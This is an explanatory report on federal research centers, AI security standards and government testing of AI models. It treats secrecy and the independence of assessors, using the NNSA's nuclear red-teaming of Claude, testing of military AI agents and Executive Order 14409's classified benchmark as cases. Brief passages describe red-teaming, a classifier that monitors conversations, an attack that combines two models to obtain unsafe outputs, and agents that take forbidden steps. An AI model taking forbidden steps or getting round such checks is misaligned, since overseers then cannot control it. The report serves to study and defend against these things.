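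Others have started to write the detailed standards for data centers that RAND did not. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the highest security level, designed so that developers can update it and still work productively.

It is much harder to tell how secure the companies are. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and noted that none of this was public. An absence of known thefts would not show that the companies are secure, since a skilled thief may leave no trace. RAND has clearly influenced how companies describe their security, but no one has publicly measured how much harder its security levels have made their models to steal.

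### MITRE's role in a federal draft

Center staff also write guidance that the government publishes under its own name. In December 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, released a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Seven of its nine authors worked for MITRE at the national cybersecurity center that NIST runs.

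The draft adapts NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. An agency could use it to decide which protections the picture sorter needs first. MITRE staff helped write the draft, so MITRE can influence organizations that have never hired it. Readers could comment until January 30, 2026, including on whether the format and recommendations were useful. The draft contained no results from organizations that had tried it.

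### Testing commercial models for nuclear knowledge

The weapons laboratories' main advantage in testing AI is that their staff know which answers would help someone build a bomb. A company cannot easily judge this because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, began red-teaming the AI company Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The tests took place in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

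After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list in a form they could share with the company. Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Anthropic says it developed the classifier jointly with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories but does not say what each laboratory contributed.

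Anthropic needed examples to test the classifier, but it wanted to protect its users' privacy, and the NNSA had information to keep secret. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, the number reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the test. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

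The test was small. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful (the 3.8 percent error rate divided by the 5.2 percent miss rate). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with all 80 labeled correctly, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

A 4 percent limit is not very reassuring, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics is harmful. In a million such conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones. If it also flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be harmful.

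The test could also have had a common-cause failure, because the NNSA supplied both the warning signs and the example prompts. If its experts had overlooked a dangerous line of questioning, it could have been missing from both the classifier and the test. Checks of the Milstar software failed in a similar way when engineers compared a wrong constant with itself.

Anthropic has used the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East were in the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately suspicious prompts from Anthropic's red team. This is useful evidence because the testers did not know the classifier was running and so could not have tailored their prompts to it.

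The classifier is the clearest example of these laboratories' work changing an AI system in public use. But Anthropic did not publish the classifier's error rates on real conversations or say whether it had stopped anyone with harmful intentions. The benefit also depends on how much a model's answers would help a would-be bomb maker, who still needs nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that physical barriers and established security practices already greatly reduce AI-related risks to nuclear materials and facilities.

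Anthropic's account does not describe what the NNSA's red team found, so outsiders can examine the classifier's test scores but not the danger that led to its development. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper about Executive Order 14409, argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith."

### Testing AI agents in command and control

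Unlike the picture sorter, which does one narrow task, an AI agent pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. In June 2026, the Defense Department announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will search intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing tests could support such promises. Its authors did not work at defense research centers, but they searched reports from FFRDCs, among other sources. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, identified eight assumptions behind those practices, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

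Suppose the agency turns its picture sorter into an agent that requests satellite pictures, remembers earlier findings and assigns work to other agents. Several problems follow:

- **It chooses its own inputs.** If testers add clouds to a scenario, the agent may request different pictures. They then cannot easily tell whether the clouds or the new pictures caused an error.
- **It changes without an update.** The agent may remember a mistaken conclusion and rely on it weeks later. Its software version is the same, so nothing prompts the agency to test it again.
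- **Its parts can behave differently together.** Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models. Attacked separately, each model complied less than 3 percent of the time.
- **Its supervisors may stop supervising.** If an officer has to approve a constant stream of usually good recommendations, approval can become automatic.

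Small error rates also become important in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without an error about 61 percent of the time. In practice each step affects the next, so errors are not independent, and testers need to run whole tasks many times. They also need to examine the steps, because an agent can reach a good answer after doing something forbidden.

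Richard and colleagues found that the public record does not support broad claims that such agents will behave acceptably. They propose ten narrower claims for assurance cases. One is that the agent is fit for a limited role in stated conditions, and they cite Kapusta and colleagues to support tying confidence to a particular role. Another is that a separate program checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent can carry them out. For the satellite agent, this program could block any attempt to redirect a satellite without an officer's approval. Engineers could test the block directly, though it would not show that the agent's judgment is good.

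They proposed no claims about human supervision because the evidence would have to come from studies of the people involved. This is a large gap, since the Defense Department has promised oversight as well as testing.

Richard and colleagues offer no experimental evidence about military agents. They inferred the problems from published methods and the properties of agents. Many of the solutions they discuss are untested in command and control, and their proposals have not yet been shown to improve a fielded system. Classified programs may already have dealt with some of the difficulties. Still, the argument about memory is hard to dismiss, because test results for an agent can become outdated even if nobody modifies it. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend that evidence expire under defined conditions and that someone be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An official would then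 have to keep deciding whether the agent should stay in service, instead of accepting its risks once.

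## What secrecy does to finding and correcting errors

Much of the work of defense research centers is secret, including the government's nuclear red-teaming of Claude. Assurance requires evidence that other people can examine, and secrecy limits who can examine it. A few cleared specialists may be enough, but they may also all miss the same mistake.

### Classification and other restrictions

The government can classify information if its release could harm national security. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets three levels: Confidential for information whose release could cause damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. Only the government can declassify information, and leaking classified information can be a crime.

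To read classified information, a person needs both a sufficient clearance and a *need to know*, meaning that their official work requires it. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who reviews satellites has no right to read classified information about submarines unless that work requires it.

*Prepublication review* is an official check of a manuscript before publication. People who have had access to classified information commonly have to submit their writing for it. Defense contracts often extend the requirement to unclassified results, so an engineer at a center may need the sponsor's permission to publish a paper that contains no secrets.

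Commercial confidentiality protects a company's business interests rather than national security. It rests on contracts and trade-secret law, and the company can waive it. A judge can order the company to show confidential documents to an opponent in a lawsuit. People who test AI models for the government often face both kinds of restriction, because the company wants to protect its methods and the government wants to protect the test.

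### The argument for secrecy

The argument for keeping assessments secret has three premises:

1. A detailed account of a test can teach attackers which weaknesses a system has and which attacks its defenders would miss.
2. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memory.
3. Agencies and companies will show cleared assessors material that they would never publish.

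If all three are true, a secret assessment can be safer and more accurate than a public one. The tests of Claude on nuclear topics are a good example, since writing the questions required classified knowledge.

Leaked questions can distort a test score. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of problems it hasn't seen before. If 30 percent of the test problems were in its training data and it memorized the answers, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58 percent. In a safety test, leaked questions can make a dangerous model look safe, because it may have learned to refuse the published prompts while still answering reworded ones.

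But the premises justify different amounts of secrecy. Leakage into training data is a reason to hide only the test questions, which an agency can do without classifying anything. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models on "exclusive data." The need for access is a reason for assessors to protect what they see, but they could still publish their conclusions. Only the danger of teaching attackers is a reason to hide results, mainly those that reveal a weakness someone could still exploit.

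### The argument against secrecy

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. An error lasts until someone who can see the evidence recognizes it.
2. Secrecy reduces the number of people who see the evidence, and those who remain tend to work in the same program and share its assumptions.
3. Officials who decide what to keep secret may have mistakes of their own to hide, and outsiders cannot easily tell a necessary secret from a convenient one.

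It follows that errors in secret work will tend to last longer, and that some will never come to light.

If each reader independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing a flaw, ten readers have about a 40 percent chance of finding it, and 100 readers have about a 99 percent chance. But ten colleagues who share a mistaken assumption may be no more likely to find the flaw than one of them alone.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that most members of the public lack the skill or patience to find technical flaws. If 100 public readers each have a 0.1 percent chance of finding a flaw, together they have only about a 10 percent chance, which is lower than that of the ten specialists. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether there are capable outsiders with a reason to look, and on whether officials can release enough for them to find errors without giving much help to an attacker.

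### The crash report in *United States v. Reynolds*

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, claiming that releasing it would endanger national security. When the trial judge offered to read the report in private, the Air Force refused that too, and the judge ruled for the widows.

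The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), by six votes to three. It held that the government may use the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. The widows then settled for $170,000, less than the $225,000 the trial judge had awarded.

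The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It recorded that the aircraft lacked the heat shields the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires, and that the crew made mistakes during the emergency. It contained no technical account of the secret equipment.

The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. A federal appeals court rejected the accusation in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force's secrecy claim could have referred to the workings of the B-29 and not only to the secret equipment. The case therefore does not prove that officials lied, but it shows that a secrecy claim can keep evidence of negligence hidden for half a century when nobody outside the agency checks the claim. The judge could have read the evidence in private with little risk to the equipment, and doing so would probably have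 exposed the problem.

One case cannot show how often this happens. The public learned about the missing heat shields only because the report eventually came out, and secrets that officials keep for good reasons rarely become widely known.

### The dispute over Lincoln Laboratory

The state secrets privilege mattered again in a dispute about missile defense. In June 1997, in an experiment called Integrated Flight Test 1A, a sensor built by Boeing observed a mock warhead and a group of decoys in space. TRW, a subcontractor, had written software to tell the warhead from the decoys. TRW later ran the software on the sensor's data and reported that the software had picked out the warhead.

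Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired in 1996, was already suing the company, alleging that it had misrepresented what its software could do. To help the Justice Department decide whether to join the suit, missile defense officials asked five scientists from FFRDCs, two of them from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to review the software. In a classified report in January 1999, the scientists judged it well designed but in need of some changes. Two months later, the department declined to join the suit.

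Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, wrote to the White House in 2000 that officials and contractors had tampered with the data and analysis to hide that simple decoys could defeat the system. In 2001, he told MIT's president that the scientists' review was itself fraudulent. A page from his research group at MIT accuses Lincoln Laboratory of involvement in an effort to suppress a government investigation.

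Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the test in *Missile Defense* (2002), which concludes that the contractors had disclosed the main problems to the program office, although they had also used vague words such as "excellent." TRW based its claim of success on only about a third of the target signals collected. The FFRDC scientists had obtained essentially the same results as TRW, but they had not processed the raw data or developed their own reference data, so GAO concluded that they had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim. As with the Milstar software, part of the independent check relied on numbers from the company under review. Secrecy slowed GAO too, as the program office took about four months to release key documents.

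MIT began its own inquiry in March 2002. Edward Crawley, the professor in charge, had a clearance and read the classified documents. In his first draft, he found no evidence of misconduct. After Postol responded, Crawley identified six unresolved questions and recommended a full investigation. MIT proposed outside investigators who also had clearances, but in May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to let them see the documents.

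*Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) explains the refusal. The agency decided that the investigators had no need to know, because their work was not "essential" to a classified contract or program. It relied partly on the state secrets privilege, which the Defense Department had invoked that January to keep some of the same documents out of Schwartz's lawsuits. A federal court had then dismissed the suits. The agency also classified Crawley's inquiry report, which contained the six questions.

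The investigation did not begin until February 2006, and the Defense Department ran it instead of MIT. Canizares and colleagues estimated that the whole process took 39 to 45 months longer than it should have. They blamed the state secrets privilege more than classification, because MIT had enough cleared people to handle secret documents. Postol's changing allegations also contributed to the delay, as did repeated breaches of confidentiality, which made suitable people reluctant to serve as investigators.

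### What the investigation found

The investigator, Brendan Godfrey of the Air Force, worked with Norman Augustine, a retired industry executive. Over nine months, they interviewed nearly 50 people and reviewed more than 160 documents. *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007) cleared the two scientists of misconduct but criticized their report.

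The main fact the scientists omitted was that a malfunction had kept the sensor from ever cooling to its normal operating temperature. They explained that they had written for about ten readers, that the people involved in the test already knew about the problem, and that the sensor had still produced adequate data. Godfrey accepted all three points but concluded that the report should have discussed the malfunction. He noted that omitting such information from a scientific journal article might have been misconduct.

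The scientists had also analyzed only 17 seconds of data. Godfrey found about seven more usable seconds, during which the software still chose the mock warhead but gave a rising probability to one of the decoys. He considered the choice of 17 seconds a matter of professional judgment. He found that official and contractor claims about what the test showed were "overly broad." Postol had therefore been partly right about the test, although the investigation rejected the charge of fraud.

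Secrecy made Postol's criticism less accurate. He worked from a draft of the scientists' report that an investigator had partly blacked out. He argued, for example, that part of their analysis had to be wrong because the sensor data contained no dominant frequency. Godfrey's investigation found one in the data, although it was not obvious in the figures Postol apparently had. Secrecy also prevented the accused scientists from using classified evidence to defend themselves in public.

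The case gives some support to both sides. Investigators with full access settled questions that an outsider with a censored draft could not. But it took them until 2007, nearly ten years after the test, and by then memories had faded and one key participant had died. Godfrey faulted the Defense Department for not starting an investigation within a reasonable time. The matter might have been resolved even later, or never, without a persistent outside critic and a university that kept pressing the department. One of GAO's own investigators later alleged that GAO had suppressed evidence of misconduct, which its management denied.

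### Publishing flaws on a schedule

Two organizations that run defense research centers also maintain public records of software flaws. In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute. People who find a flaw in a product can report it privately to CERT/CC, whose staff inform the manufacturer.

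In its early years, CERT/CC usually waited for a fix before it published anything, and critics complained that manufacturers had little reason to hurry. In 2000, it adopted a deadline, and it now normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the manufacturer has not fixed it. There is some evidence that publication speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a manufacturer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

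MITRE started a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) in 1999. It gives each software flaw a number so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. A 2014 flaw that exposed passwords on many websites, for instance, is known as both Heartbleed and CVE-2014-0160. A company can search its computers for software with a listed flaw and install the fix. The catalog has grown to hundreds of thousands of entries.

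Attackers can also read public records of software flaws, and some use them to find computers whose owners have not installed the fix. CERT/CC keeps a flaw secret while the manufacturer is likely to be working on a fix, but sets a deadline so that the manufacturer cannot keep it secret indefinitely.

The compromise suits ordinary software because millions of users have to know about a fix before they can install it. It would suit a nuclear weapon less well, because the government owns every copy, the repair could take years, and the public has nothing to install. AI models fall somewhere in between. A company can correct a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

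Public records also need funding. The Department of Homeland Security funds the CVE catalog, which had been open to everyone for 25 years when MITRE warned the program's board on April 15, 2025, that its contract would expire the next day. A lapse could have disrupted the catalog. The department's cybersecurity agency extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months. Several board members announced a new foundation intended to make the catalog less dependent on a single sponsor.

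### The certainty trough

Secrecy also affects who has doubts. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who measured the missiles' accuracy were fairly uncertain about the figures because they knew how many assumptions lay behind them. Critics of the missiles, including supporters of rival weapons, were also uncertain. The most confident people belonged to organizations that relied on the missiles but had not produced the figures themselves.

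MacKenzie's graph shows uncertainty as high among the people who produced the knowledge, lower among people at some distance from them, and high again among those further away. He called the dip the *certainty trough*. He sketched the graph from a pattern he saw in his historical research and interviews, not from measurements.

Need-to-know rules can make officials more confident in a system by keeping them from hearing the doubts of the engineers whose work they rely on. Classification can add to that confidence, because officials can dismiss outside critics who have not seen the evidence. Sandia's engineers, for example, worried about older nuclear weapons for years before the government took the worst of those weapons off alert.

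The Lincoln Laboratory dispute only partly fits the pattern. The engineers knew the sensor had run too warm, and an outsider doubted the test, while the report written for officials left the problem out. But the contractors had already reported the problem, so the omission did not necessarily mislead anyone. MacKenzie's idea is more useful as a warning that officials who feel sure about a test result should ask the people who ran the test and someone who wants the system to fail.

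### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, made classification part of how the government assesses leading AI models. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create two things.

One is a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities," such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model." The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

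The other is a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners," which the company and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for new models.

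Companies may still feel pressure to take part. In the same month, the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before making them available, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

A good reason to keep the benchmark secret is that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) grants this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but opposes the arrangement because smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot learn what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give congressional auditors a role. The Federation of American Scientists adds that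 the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. A model solves 64, but a bug in the scoring program marks eight correct solutions as wrong, so the model scores 56 and does not receive the designation. The developer might spot the bug if it could see the tasks and scores. Otherwise, the NSA's own staff would have to find it, and they would have no particular reason to question a score of 56.

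The government has also withheld information that it has not classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The White House still planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not name those companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

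On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

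The argument that disclosure would teach attackers is much weaker for this framework, because an attacker would learn little from a rule on how the government protects a company's trade secrets or from the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Some details may warrant commercial confidentiality, but those can be blacked out without withholding the whole framework.

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

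The Commerce Department already had a center for testing AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, when federal bodies began calling AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center is part of NIST, a civilian agency that normally publishes its work.

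A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was expected to continue testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story.

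Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter posted on his Senate website (2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that the center's public reports helped other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

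On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it could bring the center more prominence and money. The center had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

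But the center had not stopped publishing everything. The publications page at NIST lists several items that must date from after the June instruction:

| Item | What dates it |
|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | The model came out on June 16, 2026 |
| Joint work with the UK AI Security Institute | Listed between the two GLM assessments |
| Assessment of GLM-5.3, its successor | The model came out on August 14, 2026 |
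| Practices for responding to incidents during training and testing | Uses the center's new name, from autumn 2026 |
| Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful or difficult tasks | Open for comment until February 22, 2027 |

The draft may have appeared after the Associated Press story. If NIST allowed 90 days for comments, for example, it would have released the draft around November 24. The assessments of the Chinese models and a chemistry benchmark are harder to reconcile with a complete halt. The company Scale AI published the benchmark on October 28 through a partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

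Most likely, the pause mainly affected reports on leading American models. If so, the Associated Press was right about the reports that had prompted questions from Congress in August, but too sweeping about the center's research as a whole. The earlier arrangements were not especially open either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never provided for public transparency about its tests.

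If this explanation is correct, the center does not publish assessments of the models that outsiders most need help assessing. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and check the center's assessment of it. Few people outside an American company can test its model before release, and those who can lack the government's classified knowledge. Publishing mainly about foreign models could also mislead readers about which models have weaknesses.

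### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute also tests leading models, but it published detailed results of its cyber tests in December 2026.

Detailed reports can help outsiders find errors. Suppose a tester accidentally leaves a password where a model can find it, and the model then breaks into a simulated network. If the published report describes the setup, a reader can judge how much the password helped, and other researchers can look for the same mistake in their own tests. If the NSA's benchmark had such an error, only people with access to the benchmark could make these checks.

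Publishing reports like these has a downside, because criminals can also learn from them which models are good at breaking into networks. The criminals would still need access to the model and a way around its safeguards, and the companies that run the networks need the same information to prepare.

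## Whether a sponsored center can be an independent assessor

Outsiders cannot check the NSA's classified AI benchmark, so an independent check has to come from people with clearances who do not work for the NSA. Staff at FFRDCs are obvious candidates, since they already handle secrets and federal rules require them to be objective. But an assessor is only useful if it can report bad results, and a center may find it much harder to report results that embarrass the government than results that embarrass a company.

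### Four kinds of independence

Suppose engineers at a center examine a government test for dangerous hacking ability in AI models and find that it misses one dangerous model in five. Whether they reach that conclusion, and whether anyone acts on it, depends on four kinds of independence:

- **From the developer.** The assessor takes no money from the company that made the system and does not compete with it.
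- **From the sponsor.** The agency that pays the assessor cannot punish it for an unwelcome answer.
- **Of technical judgment.** The assessor has the data, tools and skill to reach its own answer.
- **Of publication.** The assessor can report what it found to people outside the agency without asking permission.

An assessor can be independent in one way but not in others. The FFRDC scientists who reviewed TRW's missile defense software worked for nonprofit organizations, but they relied on data TRW had processed, and their report was classified.

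### How Ramo-Wooldridge led to the Aerospace Corporation

Independence from the developer became a norm because of a conflict of interest in the missile program. In 1954, the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge to do the systems engineering for its first intercontinental missile, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The firm oversaw the manufacturers' technical work and had access to both the Air Force's plans and the manufacturers' proprietary data. It did the job well, and Atlas flew successfully before the end of 1957. An Air Force committee had predicted that such a missile could be ready by 1960.

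The firm's financial backer, Thompson Products, was the problem because it supplied parts to aircraft and car makers. Ramo-Wooldridge's contract kept it out of the hardware business, but Thompson had no such restriction. The two companies merged in 1958 to form what became TRW, and the missile division, Space Technology Laboratories (STL), became a wholly owned subsidiary. A manufacturer competing with Thompson for a missile part might therefore have had to show its designs to engineers who worked for Thompson's new parent company.

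Congressional committees investigated these conflicts between 1957 and 1959. In September 1959, a House subcommittee recommended turning STL into a nonprofit like RAND. TRW did not want to give up STL, so the Air Force asked a group of private citizens to organize a new corporation. The Aerospace Corporation was founded on June 3, 1960, with a board of directors and no staff, and six months later it had more than 1,700 employees.

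About three-quarters of the Aerospace Corporation's staff came from Space Technology Laboratories (STL), so many of the engineers who advised the Air Force had already done so at STL. The Air Force's contracts gave Aerospace access to the manufacturers' facilities, personnel and information.

The Air Force had already faced the same problem with RAND, which began inside Douglas Aircraft, and with a study office at Melpar, a test equipment maker. In both cases a nonprofit took over the work. But these arrangements protected the assessors only from manufacturers. The Air Force remained Aerospace's main customer and insisted that the government receive the corporation's assets if it dissolved. RAND's charter gave the Ford Foundation, which had paid to set RAND up, the right to decide where RAND's assets would go.

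### The proposal to use the centers for AI

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy organization, proposed using FFRDCs as the outside assessors that Executive Order 14409 lacks. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate qualified centers to assess the government's evaluation standards. The federation suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), another nonprofit that runs defense research centers.

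The case for using them has three premises:

1. The centers do not depend on AI developers for money, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. They therefore have no stake in whether the NSA designates a model as "covered."
2. They already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff, so the extra time and cost would be manageable.
3. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

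The third premise is modeled on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to authorize it. If all three premises hold, the centers could provide the missing outside check without taking over the government's authority.

### Money from developers

The first premise is mostly right about the centers but less clearly right about the organizations that run them. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) found that seven of the eight parent organizations of Defense Department centers also did other work. At RAND, other work made up about 32 percent of the total. MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory, could take an AI company's money for research on campus while the laboratory examined a test that would apply to the company's models.

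The Defense Department has sometimes insisted on completely separating a sponsored center from outside work. When MITRE proposed an affiliate for its commercial and other outside work, the department refused. MITRE's board then split off a new corporation in 1996, with its own trustees and officers and a ban on subcontracts between the two. A university could hardly split off its computer science department in this way.

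Trustees can also bring conflicts of interest. GAO reported that the 141 people on the centers' boards in fiscal year 1993 had ties to 447 companies. Fifty-one of those ties were to companies among the department's 100 largest contractors. All the trustees had disclosed their affiliations, but the department's inspector general found that the contracting officers for nine of ten centers did not personally know what those affiliations were. These figures are old, but a designating agency would still have to ask whether trustees' ties to AI companies create conflicts.

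### Clearances, facilities and skill

The centers have the facilities, but their staff time is limited. If assessing the standards took 60 technical staff a full year, it would use only about 1 percent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the department's centers. But unless Congress raised that ceiling, the department would have to give up 60 staff-years of other work. The department has also decided how to divide the ceiling among its centers, so it could shrink an unwelcome assessment without canceling it.

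A clearance does not guarantee access either. In the Lincoln Laboratory dispute, the Missile Defense Agency kept cleared investigators from seeing documents by deciding they had no need to know. An assessor of the NSA's benchmark would need a right of access like the one Aerospace received in 1960, but it would have to cover an agency's files as well as a manufacturer's.

Technical skill is harder to judge. In the 1990s, a Defense Science Board task force worried that the centers were falling behind in software and communications, where competition was pushing private companies ahead. Its chairman, England (1997), wrote in *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force* that the centers had too little incentive to innovate. The concern applies even more to AI, since companies build the strongest models. But the proposal asks the centers to judge a test of hacking ability, which also requires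 knowledge of software flaws, and SEI and MITRE have worked on those for decades. They are probably better prepared to find a mistake in such a test than to judge how a company trained its model.

### Leaving the decision to officials

Federal policy already reserves such decisions for officials, so the third premise is legally sound, but it leaves open what happens when a center and an agency disagree. For example, the NSA's director could keep using the test after reading that it misses one dangerous model in five, and would never have to explain why.

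Space launches have a similar division of authority but a stronger check. If the commander ignores a warning from Aerospace and the rocket explodes, everyone involved knows. If a secret test fails to detect that a model is dangerous, the model may cause no visible harm for months, and investigators may never connect the harm to the test.

GAO raised the opposite concern, that officials might depend on a center too much. Its guidelines for hiring contractors advised agencies to keep their own institutional memory, but a center is supposed to hold that memory for its sponsor. Officials who cannot evaluate a center's advice may approve whatever it recommends. The NSA has many hacking experts of its own, so for this benchmark the greater danger is that it will ignore a center's advice.

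### What a sponsor can do to a center

The federation's argument needs a fourth premise, that the centers are independent of the NSA, and this is its weakest point. All four centers it names work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. IDA's center descends from a division that IDA founded around 1960 to support the NSA. The other three have a different sponsor, the department's research office, but that office answers to the same secretary as the NSA. Under the order, the NSA's director consults other Defense Department representatives, as appropriate, before deciding which models are covered, according to a summary by the think tank IAPS.

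The Ramo-Wooldridge affair led to rules against siding with a manufacturer, but those rules do little to help engineers who need to report problems with a test that their own sponsor's department wrote.

Sponsors have punished centers before. Johns Hopkins University ran the Operations Research Office for the Army, and it refused when the Army wanted to remove the office's director, Ellis Johnson. In 1961, the Army and the university ended the contract, and the Army replaced the office with the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), which a senior member of the old staff jokingly called "Relax and Cooperate." RAC took over the office's staff and research program without Johnson.

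The Air Force was similarly annoyed when RAND did not support its B-70 bomber. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this initially cut RAND's 1961 budget by half, to $7 million. The Defense Department restored the money before its budget went to Congress. RAND was also doing a lot of work for the secretary's office, and having a second patron may have helped.

Two cases from the early 1960s cannot show how often this happens, and a technical test leaves less room for argument than a study of bomber policy. But a sponsor still assigns a center's work and decides whether to recommend renewal. In 1995, less than a tenth of the Defense Department centers' funding came from their own budget lines. Most came from the programs they worked on, so a program could be paying for advice about itself.

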